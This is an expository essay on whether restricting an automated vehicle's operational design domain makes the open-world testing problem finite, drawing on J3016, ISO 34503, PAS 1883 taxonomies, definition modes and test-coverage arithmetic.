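# Does Restricting the Operational Design Domain Make the Open World Finite?

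## The completeness problem and the reply from the operational design domain

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole task of driving a road vehicle: steering, accelerating, braking, watching the road and responding to what happens on it. Much of this ability comes from machine learning. Developers train models on traffic they have recorded, then test the resulting system in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads. They also declare an operational design domain (ODD), the operating conditions for which they have designed the system, such as motorways in daylight and dry weather. Customers and regulators need the declaration to know where the vehicle can go. The declaration is also important in safety arguments because it seems to resolve an old worry about learned systems, that no dataset contains everything a vehicle may meet.

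The open-world argument is the precise form of this worry. Nobody can ever show that the training data is complete, because the world can always produce a kind of situation that nobody listed. People who train and test a model usually make the closed-world assumption, which is that the data in training, testing and operation all come from the same distribution, but nothing guarantees this on the road. Suppose a developer has recordings of every type of traffic light in the country, in every kind of weather, and the vehicle then comes up behind a flatbed lorry carrying a dozen upright traffic lights at 50 miles an hour. Nobody had listed traffic lights that move. Adding such lorries to the training data would improve it, but would give no reason to think that no surprises remain.

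More driving does not by itself solve the completeness problem, which is separate from the problem of quantity. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) uses the common name for the quantity problem, the "billion-miles" challenge. As automation rises, the space of situations to test grows, and so does the evidence that a safety claim requires. A developer with enough simulators could hope to work through a very large space of known situations, but that space did not include the lorry full of traffic lights.

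### Levels, domains and safety cases

The usual vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle and aerospace industries. Engineers mostly call it J3016. It sorts driving automation into levels 0 to 5 and reserves the term "automated driving system" (ADS) for levels 3 to 5, at which the system performs the entire driving task while engaged.

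At level 3, a person in the vehicle or at a remote station need not supervise but must be ready to take over when the system signals. At level 4, the system handles the fallback, which is the response when it can no longer drive as designed. It can bring the vehicle to a stable stopped state, called a minimal risk condition, without human help. A level 5 system can do the same, and its designers have set no limits on the conditions in which it can drive.

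J3016 defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". Its examples are restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the required presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics. The definition introduces them with "including, but not limited to", so they show what sort of condition belongs in an ODD and leave the list open. Any written ODD is a finite document, but J3016 gives no rule for when the writer of an ODD has listed enough conditions.

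Under J3016, a feature has only one ODD, however many variables define it, and the feature operates as designed only when all of those variables meet their criteria at once. The ODD, like the level of driving automation, expresses the manufacturer's intention. SAE International presents J3016 as descriptive, with no requirements, and notes that the limits of an ODD may reflect revenue or risk management as well as technology.

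A level 5 system has to manage any road in its region of the world where a typically skilled human driver could reasonably drive. It may pull over in a white-out or at a flooded road, as a person would, and it may stay inside one country for legal or business reasons, but it has no design limits of weather, hour or place. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the international specification for writing ODDs, calls the ODD at level 5 "unlimited". A reply to the open-world argument that relies on the ODD can therefore apply only to levels 3 and 4. That still includes a driverless vehicle confined to one geofenced city centre, which J3016 places at level 4 and warns against calling fully automated.

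A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The ODD supplies the stated environment, so ISO treats the ODD definition as an essential part of the work behind a safety case. In a thesis on testing automated vehicles, O'Malley describes developers presenting such a case to regulators and the public to justify their claim that a vehicle is safe on open roads.

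### One lorry on one trip

One of J3016's examples is a driverless lorry that picks up parts at a sea port and takes them along a fixed route to a distribution centre 30 miles away. Its ODD consists of daytime operation within the port and on the named roads. Suppose the developer also rules out anything heavier than light rain, which it defines as less than 2.5 millimetres an hour, a figure that ISO uses as an illustration. The developer has then undertaken only that the lorry can operate within these limits.

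The target operational domain (TOD) is the set of conditions where the lorry will actually work. Here it includes the real port and 30 miles of road over a whole year, with squalls off the sea, mid-afternoon dusk in winter, and a stretch where a utility company has dug up one lane. The *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance Framework* (2023), from the British vehicle engineering firm HORIBA MIRA, describes the ODD as the design intent and the TOD as the deployment reality. It proposes that the TOD identify the exact route or geofenced area, not just generic attributes. This makes sense for the lorry, because two port roads may share every generic attribute but differ at the one junction that causes trouble.

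ISO is not quite settled on whether the TOD or the ODD is larger. It writes in one sentence of its specification that the TOD will often be a superset of the ODD, in another that the ODD of a system operating in a TOD can generally be expected to be the superset, and in a third that either may be the superset. These statements are compatible if the second describes what a deployment ought to achieve and the first describes what tends to happen. Where the TOD extends beyond the ODD, ISO calls for measures to mitigate the risk.

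The current operational domain (COD) is the set of conditions around the vehicle at this moment. At 2:40 on a November afternoon, the lorry is twelve miles out on a named road, in daylight and drizzle of one millimetre an hour, and its COD lies inside its ODD. Fifteen minutes later, the rain reaches four millimetres an hour. The vehicle has not changed and is still on its route and in its TOD, but its COD is now outside its ODD. This change is called an ODD exit, or a missed exit if the system does not recognise it.

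J3016 sets a slightly looser boundary than the rain gauge does. Under its note on the definition, a temporary change need not count as an exit, since the ADS determines when conditions require the fallback. The example is a level 3 motorway feature that needs clearly visible lane lines. If the paint is worn over a short stretch, the feature keeps operating by other means, such as a digital map or the vehicle in front. If the lines disappear for longer, it asks the person to take over.

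### How the standards developed

The first version of J3016, issued in January 2014, did not include the concept of an ODD. It used the term "driving mode", which SAE International later dropped because it was imprecise and excluded many of the conditions that characterise an ODD. The April 2021 edition is still the latest from SAE International, which prepared it jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The two bodies also publish a technically equivalent text as ISO/SAE PAS 22736 (2021). A new edition is in preparation. ISO's record marks the 2021 text for revision as of October 2025, and DIN, the German standards institute, dates the start of the project to August 2023.

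J3016 gives little detail, by design, about what an ODD should contain. The British standards body BSI addressed this in August 2020 with PAS 1883, a specification whose technical author was Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick. Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, adopted the J3016 definition and set out a minimum taxonomy of attributes, the named properties, such as road type or rainfall rate, that a developer uses to build an ODD. The specification did not prescribe a format for writing these attributes.

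ISO 34503, the *Road Vehicles* standard of August 2023, built on that taxonomy, added format requirements, and defined the TOD and the COD. BSI withdrew the 2020 specification on 25 March 2025. By then it had reused the number PAS 1883 for a guide, *Operational design domain. Implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023. Guide* (2025), which gives practical guidance on applying the ISO standard and adds attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users. A citation of PAS 1883 in a 2022 paper therefore refers to the specification, but in a 2026 paper it may well refer to the guide.

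### The reply in four premises

Recent technical papers usually make this reply in passing, when they explain what an ODD is useful for. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025), which reviews ways of generating test scenarios, says that the ODD "constrains the search space of possible scenarios" to those relevant to the system's intended scope. The Pkl paper treats the ODD as a subset of driving conditions in which safe operation must be assured, and expects a formal definition to make it easier to analyse how much of that subset the tests have covered. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) applies the point to the safety case, whose scope the ODD also limits.

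These remarks support the claim that an ODD makes the task smaller, which hardly anyone would dispute. To answer the open-world argument, though, an ODD has to make the task small enough to finish. J3016 gives the most encouraging example, driverless people movers and airport shuttles, which have run at level 4 for decades on fixed courses behind physical barriers, protected from the weather and other outside events. A level 3 feature on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, faces what SAE International calls a significantly higher technological bar, even though its level is lower. Anyone who gives the reply is assuming that a careful choice of ODD can make a road vehicle's task similar enough to the airport shuttle's.

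McDermid (2020), in a set of slides on assuring autonomous systems, comes nearest to setting the reply out as an argument. The slides contrast an open world, which is hard to assure, with a closed one, which is bounded and relatively easy, and place between them a "defined world" that an ODD creates by constraining the open one. The approach, which McDermid attributes to the company FiveAI, starts by specifying the ODD and the rules that go with it. The system then has to perform safely within the ODD, detect any excursion from it, and behave safely on an excursion. Written out in full, the reply has four premises:

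1. Description: developers can write down the conditions in which the system is to drive.
2. Coverage: data and tests can cover what the developers have written down.
3. Containment: in operation the system stays inside the written conditions, or notices that it has left them.
4. Safe exit: once the system has left them, it is safe.

Each of these appears in published standards or research. Description is the purpose of the BSI and ISO taxonomies, though *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* accepts that completely defining a complex open world could be intractable, and looks for an effective and efficient definition instead. Coverage is the basis of a rule for safety-relevant systems in *Setting AI in context* (Heyn and colleagues, 2022), a case study of how practitioners define operating contexts. Under that rule, developers can guarantee a given level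 of safety only in an ODD they have clearly specified and tested, and can guarantee none outside it. J3016 makes containment part of the design, since all level 3 and 4 features are "designed to monitor and enforce their ODD limitations while engaged". For safe exit, ISO asks for mechanisms that carry out fallback manoeuvres when the vehicle reaches the edge of its ODD.

Together the premises make an argument by cases. At any moment the COD is either inside the written ODD or outside it. If inside, the developer has trained and tested for it, and the vehicle drives safely. If outside, the system detects this and enters a safe state. The vehicle is safe either way, and nobody has had to collect data on the whole world. The open world still exists outside the ODD, but all the system has to do there is hand over control or stop.

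The example of the lorry from the port shows why the conclusion needs all four premises. Description fails if, for example, the definition has no entry for the mud that tractors leave on the road at harvest. The lorry then counts as inside its ODD on a surface for which nobody prepared it, and a monitor that checks only the listed attributes does not detect the problem. If coverage fails, the lorry can go wrong at noon on a dry day on its own route, and nothing triggers the fallback because the lorry has not left its ODD. If containment fails, the lorry keeps driving after the rain passes 2.5 millimetres an hour and never uses its stopping manoeuvre, even though the manoeuvre works. If only safe exit fails, the lorry detects the rain at once but can stop only in its lane, just beyond a blind bend.

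McDermid's slides put the words "Not independent" beside the claims that the system is safe in its ODD, detects its ODD and safely reaches a minimal risk condition. The item on detecting an excursion also has the query "In advance?" and a note about weather. Heavy rain, for example, takes the lorry out of its ODD, and it can also blur the cameras the system needs to detect this and lengthen the lorry's stopping distance. A developer with good evidence for each claim separately would still have to show that all three hold together in such rain.

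## How an ODD definition is written

The reply's first premise is that developers can write down the conditions in which a system is to drive. This depends on a taxonomy and a definition. The taxonomy lists attributes that any developer might need, and the definition uses some of them to state where one system can operate. Khastgir's taxonomy and the one in the ISO standard have largely the same structure. To write a definition, a developer goes through the taxonomy, chooses attribute values, and combines them into statements.

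### Branches, attributes and values

Both taxonomies have three main branches. Scenery is everything that stays in one place, such as roads, junctions, tunnels and traffic lights. Environmental conditions are weather, airborne particles, light and connectivity (the radio and satellite links that some vehicles rely on). Dynamic elements are the things that move, including the automated vehicle. In borderline cases, ISO puts an opening bridge under scenery because it changes state but not location, and Khastgir counts parked cars as traffic.

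Each branch divides into attributes and sub-attributes. Under scenery, Khastgir lists zones, drivable area, junctions, special structures, fixed road structures and temporary ones. Drivable area has six attributes, and one of them, surface, divides further. A surface has a type (loose, segmented or uniform), features such as cracks and potholes, and temporary conditions (ice, flooding, mirage, snow, standing water, wetness and contamination). Khastgir's examples of contamination are leaves, oil, mud and rocks. The taxonomy therefore covers the harvest mud that threatened the port lorry, so a developer who leaves it out of a definition is responsible for the omission.

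An attribute's value can be a yes or no, a name from a fixed set, or a measured range. Khastgir requires wind as an average speed and a gust speed, in metres per second, and rainfall in millimetres per hour. Snowfall is classed by visibility, which is more than a kilometre in light snow and less than half a kilometre in heavy snow. ISO asks the writer to supply an objective measurement for every attribute.

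The developer also decides how far down the hierarchy to go. A definition that stops at "rainfall" includes every intensity of rain, because both documents treat all sub-attributes of a chosen attribute as part of the definition. If the lorry can handle only light rain, the developer has to go one level further and specify the limit of 2.5 millimetres an hour.

Zones work in a similar way. ISO's list includes "port zone" and "freight distribution centre", the two ends of the lorry's route. Once a developer names a zone, everything inside it belongs to the ODD unless the definition explicitly excludes it. This saves the developer from listing every kerb in a port, but the port will change after the definition is written. *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2020), by the British transport innovation centre Connected Places Catapult, points out that an ODD defined only as an area on a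 map changes whenever the roads in that area change. The centre recommends that the definition state which changes it allows, and that the developer treat any other change as an ODD exit.

### Inclusions, exclusions and conditions

Khastgir's annex shows two ways of setting out the chosen values. One is a checklist with a row for each attribute and an entry such as "Yes", "No" or "Minimum 3.7 m". The other is a text made of statements that begin "we allow" or "we do not allow", each followed by a list in brackets. The text can also link two attributes in one condition, as in the annex's example, where the system may use motorways except in rain. A checklist can have a row for motorways and another for rain, but it has no obvious place for the combination.

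Conditions can also reduce what the system does without stopping it. ISO gives the example of a vehicle that may travel at 70 km/h in the dry and 40 km/h in rain. A boundary can include a time limit as well. For example, it might allow up to two minutes of heavy rain.

Connected Places Catapult proposes a limit on how far a writer can shrink an ODD by excluding conditions. It suggests that a "reasonable" ODD for a level 4 vehicle should contain only conditions that people can predict before the vehicle is committed to them. Urban roads in daylight meet this requirement, because maps show the roads and almanacs give the hours of daylight. A motorway ODD that excludes being overtaken does not, because another driver may overtake at any moment. Excluding cyclists may be reasonable if the vehicle keeps to roads with restricted access. Under this proposal, an exclusion is useful only if something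 outside the document, such as a gate or a timetable, helps to enforce it.

### The Capri shuttle

The annex also contains a definition from a real trial, in which the Capri project tested an automated shuttle off the public road at Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. Its checklist has "No" for every class of public road and for parking, and "Yes" for shared space, where the shuttle mixes with pedestrians and cyclists. It allows straight paths, curves and slopes. Lanes, signs and path edges are marked "Not applicable". For surface conditions, the checklist rules out ice, flooding, potholes, ruts and loose material. It allows wet ground and cracks, as well as snow and standing water in "small depths only".

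The text version repeats the permitted scenery and adds the other two branches. It allows wind up to 15 metres per second, rain up to 10 millimetres an hour, light or moderate snowfall, and driving by day or night. The permitted road users are vulnerable road users, animals and "non-motorized agents". On the scales Khastgir offers, the trial's ODD extends to a near gale and heavy rain.

Many cases are now easy to decide. Two engineers working independently would agree that the definition does not rule out a cyclist on a wet asphalt path at night in rain of 8 millimetres an hour. They would also agree that the shuttle has left its ODD if the rain rises to 12 millimetres an hour.

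The checklist allows snow in "small depths" without giving a figure, while the text version allows "snow" without any limit, so 20 centimetres on the path would presumably be excluded by the checklist but allowed by the text. The rainfall limit doesn't specify the time interval or area over which to average, although Khastgir's own requirements include both. The definition also has no entry for the shuttle's speed, which the taxonomy lists as a separate attribute. Khastgir's glossary allows vulnerable road users to include motorcyclists, so the definition can admit a motorcycle, but it doesn't mention a park maintenance crew's van.

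The annex illustrates formats, and the project may well have kept fuller documents for the trial itself. Still, this is a short definition for one vehicle in one park, and it appears in the specification that explains how to write such definitions. Besides the van, it omits fog, junctions, connectivity, vegetation and surface contamination, all of which the taxonomy lists.

### The default rule

Anyone applying an ODD definition needs a rule for conditions it does not mention, which might include fog. Connected Places Catapult described two such rules in 2020. Under a restrictive definition, anything not listed as allowed is outside the ODD, while under a permissive one, anything not listed as forbidden is inside it.

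The terms "restrictive" and "permissive" are easy to confuse, because a restrictive definition mostly lists what is allowed. Connected Places Catapult itself reverses them in one paragraph, calling "not dirt roads" restrictive and "Motorways only" permissive. ASAM, an association of carmakers, suppliers and toolmakers that develops file formats for the industry, warns that lawyers use the words the other way round. A lawyer would call "the court allows act x" permissive, but in an ODD the same wording belongs to the restrictive mode.

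The Capri text gives different answers under the two rules. The last row of the table is a hypothetical case in which the organisers of a charity run have put up an inflatable arch across the path, and the taxonomy has no entry for such an arch.

| Condition in the park | In the taxonomy? | In the Capri text? | Restrictive rule | Permissive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet path | Yes | Allowed | Inside | Inside |
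| Fog | Yes | No mention | Outside | Inside |
| Ice on the path | Yes | No mention | Outside | Inside |
| Trees beside the path | Yes | No mention | Outside | Inside |
| Inflatable arch | No | No mention | Outside | Undefined |

The row for ice shows that the default can change whether a condition is allowed. The checklist forbids ice, but the text version lists only permissions and doesn't mention it. The text therefore forbids ice under the restrictive rule but allows it under the permissive one. The restrictive rule would also forbid trees, and a shuttle that had to stop for vegetation could hardly operate in a park. Neither rule, applied to the whole text, gives what its writers must have meant.

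For this reason, nobody proposes a single rule for every line. ASAM recommends a restrictive default for the whole definition, but individual statements can include or exclude, whichever is convenient. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) explains that a writer can set the mode globally or for each attribute. The Capri text could then be permissive about roadside vegetation and restrictive about weather. ISO's format requirements treat the "type of definition mode" as a separate item. The mode matters there because ISO lets a developer leave out attributes that are irrelevant to the system. Without a stated mode, a reader cannot tell whether the developer judged a missing attribute irrelevant or forgot it.

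The choice of rule does not change how many foggy mornings the park has, but it changes which of the four premises matter for fog. Under the permissive rule, the developer has committed to the shuttle working in fog, so the coverage premise fails if the training data contains no fog. Under the restrictive rule, the developer is not obliged to provide data on fog, but the shuttle has to recognise fog as an exit and stop safely, so safety in fog depends on the containment and safe exit premises.

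The restrictive rule is still the better default for safety. It fits the J3016 definition because, as Connected Places Catapult argues, nobody can have "specifically designed" a system to function with a feature that nobody foresaw. It also makes omissions less harmful. A developer who forgets to mention fog loses some hours of service, provided that the shuttle detects the fog, and nobody can take the omission as a promise that the shuttle can operate in it.

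The proviso is hardest to meet for the arch, which the restrictive rule places outside the ODD without giving software a way to identify it as outside. Connected Places Catapult describes searching a scenario library in which engineers have labelled each test scenario with its features. Suppose the taxonomy has features A to Z and the system can handle C to Y. A restrictive definition lists C to Y, and a permissive one lists A, B and Z. Both definitions give the same query for scenarios inside the ODD: NOT (A OR B OR Z). The two modes are therefore interchangeable for features in the taxonomy. But a scenario containing the arch has none of the labels A, B or Z, so the query returns it as inside the ODD, even under a restrictive definition.

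Connected Places Catapult suggests adding an "other" value at each level of the hierarchy, so that engineers can label the arch as an unusual structure and a definition can exclude it. This would fix the library search, because a person has already looked at the scene and seen that it is odd. On the path, the shuttle would have to recognise this itself. The centre accepts that any system for monitoring the ODD has its own design specification, and that the vehicle may not detect that it has left the ODD when something happens outside that specification. It gives the example of an asteroid landing on a motorway, and does not expect a reasonable regulator to require every vehicle to detect this.

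### Machine-readable definitions

A formal language forces the writer to be exact. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* observes that existing taxonomies typically rely on natural language and offer no standard way to exchange definitions, which makes them hard to use in automated testing. ASAM published a concept for a standard format, called OpenODD, in February 2022 (ASAM, 2022), and released version 1.0.0 on 3 April 2025. According to ASAM (2025), OpenODD has a common data model that engineers can write out as YAML (a plain-text data format), as a spreadsheet, or in the language that ASAM already uses for test scenarios. It can represent the TOD and the COD as well as the ODD.

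In one of the two draft notations in the 2022 concept, the rule about motorways and rain becomes "SUITABLE Motorway EXCEPT WHEN Rain". ASAM compares the meaning of such statements to a database query that selects every permitted situation. In mathematical terms, suppose the taxonomy has n attributes, and let V₁ to Vₙ be their sets of possible values. A definition is then a function

f : V₁ × V₂ × … × Vₙ → {inside, outside}

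which gives a verdict for every combination of values. ASAM requires the verdict to be binary, so the writer has to turn any fuzzy limit into a sharp one. "Small depths only" would not qualify, and the writer would have to choose a number of centimetres. The language also makes contradictions between statements easier for software to catch, and with a default mode in place no combination goes without a verdict, however many combinations there are.

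Before f can return a verdict, someone or something has to describe the situation s in terms of the attributes. If d(s) is that description, the verdict is f(d(s)), and two situations with the same description get the same verdict, however else they differ. Suppose a definition records whether a path is wet but has no attribute for leaves. A wet path and a wet path covered in leaves have the same description, and f puts both inside the ODD. Making f more precise would not distinguish them, because the description omits the leaves.

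ASAM makes the same distinction about completeness. A definition can be complete relative to a taxonomy, meaning that it places every listed attribute inside or outside the ODD. The taxonomy can never be exhaustive, because the system works in what ASAM calls an open context, where nobody can specify every aspect beforehand. In ASAM's notation, a blank definition that names only its taxonomy and mode is already complete in the relative sense, because permissive mode allows everything on the list and restrictive mode allows nothing. ASAM notes that a blank permissive definition would absurdly allow an ordinary vehicle to use a lane 1.5 metres wide, and recommends always setting numerical limits explicitly.

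Pkl, the language in the other proposal, is a configuration language that Apple developed for managing large sets of settings. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* puts the ISO taxonomy in a template, which a developer fills in for a particular system. The template can reject impossible entries, such as a speed limit above a global maximum. The developer has to choose the side of the road on which traffic drives, because that attribute has no default, but can leave attributes with defaults unchanged. The paper classes its definitions as restrictive because the developer must specify parameters explicitly, but this is true only of attributes without a default. Whoever wrote the template has already set the others, perhaps years earlier and for a different vehicle, so a careful team would review every default before relying on it.

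### A minimum list

The standards bodies do not claim that their lists are complete. Khastgir calls the 2020 taxonomy a minimum and describes its environmental attributes as "many of those with the highest expected impact". Developers may add attributes, and ISO asks them to put each one at the right place in the hierarchy and justify it. The published list has also grown. Air temperature was optional in 2020 but had its own heading in 2023, when ISO also added ports, freight distribution centres and roadside snowbanks. BSI's 2025 guide extended the list again and explained the grammar of definitions in more detail.

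Adding an element to a taxonomy can change the meaning of existing definitions, and Connected Places Catapult identifies a different error for each mode. An old permissive definition automatically admits the new element, so the vehicle may operate in conditions nobody designed it for. An old restrictive definition excludes the new element. If engineers use that definition to choose tests, they will never test the vehicle against the new element, even though it may meet the element on the road. The centre concludes that neither mode prevents such errors. It recommends that every definition specify the version of the taxonomy it uses, and that a migration tool show the writer each change of meaning.

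Felske and colleagues found that existing ODD concepts did not cover farm machines, which work the land as they drive and have to deal with soil and growing crops. Their framework adds a layer for the farming process to an established six-layer model of road scenarios. They check whether a definition is complete by comparing it with scenarios derived from the extended model, and revise it repeatedly. This can reveal a mismatch between the definition and the model, but not a condition missing from both.

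ISO is the most direct in conceding that, in practice, no written ODD will be "exhaustive enough to cover all attributes or occurrences in a TOD". Its remedy is an objective boundary, with a fallback manoeuvre when the vehicle reaches it. This is sound for occurrences beyond a listed limit, such as rain at four millimetres an hour, but weaker for missing attributes, because a boundary defined by rain, light and road type does not specify whether leaves are inside or outside it. On ISO's own account, then, the description premise is true only in a limited sense, because developers can describe conditions precisely but cannot list all those the vehicle will meet.

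Much therefore depends on how well the vehicle monitors its surroundings. Khastgir requires the ADS to monitor itself and the ODD attributes, and ISO requires the ADS or a dispatcher to be able to compare the ODD with the COD. But both documents place "the monitoring requirements of the ODD attributes" outside their scope, so neither specifies how accurate or fast the monitoring must be. The scope in BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, the consultation page for the 2025 guide, includes support for monitoring but keeps the same exclusion.

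The standards are still useful because they let a manufacturer, an insurer and a city council use one set of terms, so that a limit such as 2.5 millimetres of rain an hour means the same to all of them. Engineers can also test such a limit. ISO requires developers to compare their test scenarios with the ODD definition to see how much of it the tests cover. It also recommends tests inside the ODD, across its boundary and outside it, including attempts to switch the system on where it should stay off.

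A shared vocabulary also lets people find a mismatch before any vehicle moves. ASAM gives the example of a city that expects automated vehicles to cope with dense traffic, fog and snow, and rules out only lorries. A manufacturer offers a vehicle that can handle medium traffic, sun and rain, but not cyclists. Comparing the two definitions shows that the vehicle should not drive itself in that city, because it may meet cyclists, dense traffic, fog or snow there. The comparison covers only the attributes in the two definitions, so it will not reveal a conflict over fallen leaves if neither party has listed them.

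## Why a finite list of categories still holds unlimited situations

The coverage premise requires data and tests to cover whatever the developers have written down. Once the writer of an ODD definition has divided continuous attributes such as wind speed into ranges, only finitely many combinations of values remain. A team with enough time could run a test in each combination, or cell. There can be very many cells, although a narrow ODD has far fewer. The larger difficulty is that a single cell can contain any number of different situations, so testing every cell may not cover the ODD.

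### Counting the cells

The taxonomy Khastgir published in 2020 is detailed enough for a rough count. The table below uses only its classes of rain, snow and wind, and adds "none" for rain and snow.

| Attribute | Values counted | Number | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | None, then light rain to cloudburst | 6 | 6 |
| Snowfall | None, light, moderate, heavy | 4 | 24 |
| Wind | Calm to hurricane force | 13 | 312 |
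| Light | Day, low ambient light, night | 3 | 936 |
| Cloud | Clear, partly cloudy, overcast | 3 | 2,808 |
| Road type | Motorway to shared space | 7 | 19,656 |
| Surface type | Loose, segmented, uniform | 3 | 58,968 |
| Surface conditions | Seven, each present or absent | 2⁷ = 128 | 7,547,904 |
| Particulates | Five, each present or absent | 2⁵ = 32 | 241,532,928 |

The result is more than 241 million cells, not counting junctions, traffic or the vehicle's speed. Adding three more attributes with ten values each would raise the total to about 240 billion. At one minute per test, one simulator would take about 459 years to test all 241 million cells, and a thousand simulators would take a little under six months.

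Many of these combinations are impossible. A cloudburst does not fall from a clear sky, and a flooded road cannot also be dry. Removing the impossible combinations takes care, because a few that look impossible do occur. A road can be wet without rain if a water main has burst, and snow can lie on the ground for days after it falls.

A restricted ODD removes far more. The lorry that carries parts from the port runs only by day and in no more than light rain. Suppose its developer also excludes snowfall, winds above a strong breeze, any surface other than asphalt or something equally uniform, and roads with ice, flooding or lying snow. The route uses two road types, and the only particulate allowed is sea spray. This leaves two values for rain, seven for wind, three for cloud, two for road type, sixteen combinations of surface conditions, and two values for spray (present or absent). Multiplying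 these gives 2,688 cells, about one ninety-thousandth of the original number, and one simulator could visit them all in two days.

These cells describe only the surroundings. *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (Koopman and Fratrik, 2019) argues that developers have to validate a vehicle along four axes together: the ODD, the detection of and response to objects and events, the vehicle's manoeuvres, and its handling of faults. For each combination of factors, the developer must either show that the system copes or declare the combination outside the intended operation. With ten manoeuvres and ten kinds of fault, the lorry's 2,688 cells would become 268,800, even without counting objects and events. Koopman and Fratrik accept that limited ODDs remove much of this work for many vehicles.

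### Testing pairs of values

Engineers rarely test every combination of settings in ordinary software. They often use pairwise testing instead, which requires every pair of values from two different attributes to appear together in at least one test. The full count above has 19 attributes, seven with several values and twelve that are either present or absent, which give 1,812 pairs of values. Each test sets all 19 attributes and so covers 171 pairs. The two attributes with the most values, wind class with 13 and road type with seven, form 13 × 7 = 91 pairs. Each test can contain only one of these 91 pairs, so a pairwise suite needs at least 91 tests.

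The reduction from 241 million to about 91 is attractive. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) anticipates pairwise coverage of ODD parameters in its guidance on machine learning, according to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026). For road vehicles, *WM-Cov* (2026) scores sets of simulated tests partly on single categories and partly on pairs, because driving failures often come from an interaction between context and behaviour.

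Pairwise testing can miss a failure that needs three or more conditions at once. Suppose a vehicle fails only in a near gale, on a motorway, in heavy rain and at dusk. Wind, road type, rain and light have 13 × 7 × 6 × 3 = 1,638 combinations. A suite of 91 tests can cover at most one in eighteen of them, so it will probably miss the one that causes the failure. NIST, the US national metrology laboratory, attributes the fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode to a very rare combination of four factors: a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car.

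NIST's remedy is to test larger combinations. In the software that its researchers and others have studied, all or nearly all failures involved six or fewer factors, so NIST expects tests of every five-way to seven-way combination to give high assurance. Testing every six-way combination in the full count would take at least 13 × 7 × 6 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 19,656 tests, which is still practical.

However, the rule applies only to factors that someone has already made into parameters. Khastgir's taxonomy has entries for light and cloud but none for a truck's colour, height or angle to the car. A team could therefore test all 241 million cells without placing a white truck at that angle against a bright sky.

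### Many situations in one cell

An ODD definition assigns each situation s to a cell, c(s), according to its attribute values. The number of cells is finite, but this does not limit the number of situations. If there are infinitely many situations, at least one cell must contain infinitely many of them, since finitely many cells with finitely many situations each would hold a finite total.

Some of this variety is probably harmless. The class "moderate rain" covers infinitely many rates, from 2.5 to 7.6 millimetres an hour, but few engineers would expect a vehicle to work at 5.1 and fail at 5.2.

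"Surface contamination", one of the seven surface conditions in the count, is harder to dismiss because leaves, oil, mud and rocks cause different problems. Oil reduces grip, leaves can hide the lane markings, and the lorry may need to steer around a rock. Contamination is present in half of the lorry's 2,688 cells. A developer could cover all 1,344 by scattering a few leaves along the kerb in each test, and still have no evidence about a diesel spill on a bend or the mud that tractors leave at harvest.

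The developer could split contamination into four attributes, one for each kind. The lorry's domain would then have 21,504 cells, but "rocks" would still include both gravel and a boulder, anywhere on the road. Each further division makes the cells narrower and more numerous, and nothing in the taxonomy determines where to stop.

Koopman and Fratrik show how much objects and events vary. They compiled their lists from experience with a range of autonomous vehicle projects and describe them as almost certainly incomplete. Their list of other road users includes funeral processions, street dining, draft animals and endangered species. Moving objects include cargo spills and low-flying aircraft. A vehicle must also avoid reacting to harmless things, such as a bouncing drink can, a steel bridge joint or falling leaves. The list of events includes civilians directing traffic, defiant jaywalkers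 and people who reserve parking spaces with chairs.

Most of these fit into an existing cell. A funeral procession is slow traffic, and a horse pulling a cart is an animal with a vehicle. The flatbed lorry carrying a dozen upright traffic lights counts in the taxonomy as a lorry on a dry road in daylight. That cell may be among the best tested, because developers have so much data for it.

### Letting one test stand for a cell

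Testing one situation from each cell is enough only if the system is safe in all of a cell's situations or in none of them. In other words, if c(s) = c(t) for two situations s and t, the system must be safe in both or in neither. The result of one test then holds for every situation in its cell, however many there are.

This claim is about one system and one set of cells, and a developer can refute it by finding two situations in the same cell, one in which the vehicle is safe and one in which it is not. The efficient way to look for such a pair is to hold the listed attributes fixed and vary everything else, such as the colour of the truck, the thickness of the mud and the position of the rock. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning* (2022) describes a related method for measured parameters. The method divides the range of two parameters into a square grid,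 lets the other parameters vary freely within each square, and uses a simplified model of the driving system to compute how unsafe the worst case in that square could be.

Confirming the claim takes much more work. If 300 randomly chosen variations within a cell all pass, the developer can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in a hundred such variations would fail. Doing this in each of the lorry's cells would take 806,400 tests. The result would apply only to the kinds of variation the developer sampled, and it would not rule out failures among them.

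Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, give a small, clear counterexample from rail to the idea that a finite list of categories means a finite number of situations. They propose dividing an ODD into "micro-ODDs", each narrow enough for a team to derive its tests systematically, and building the safety argument up from these. In their example, a shunting locomotive in a simulated version of the Munich North yard drives from a dead-end track into an arrival track in sunny weather between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. They divided the route into four sections, starting a new one wherever the track layout changed.

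The tests used plain cubes as obstacles instead of a list of animals and objects. The locomotive's detector looks for clusters of laser reflections in its path without trying to classify them, so an obstacle's presence should matter more than its identity. The cubes' edge length ranged from zero (no obstacle) to three metres (roughly the dimensions of a freight wagon) in half-metre steps. Eight obstacle arrangements, each run at all seven sizes, made 56 tests.

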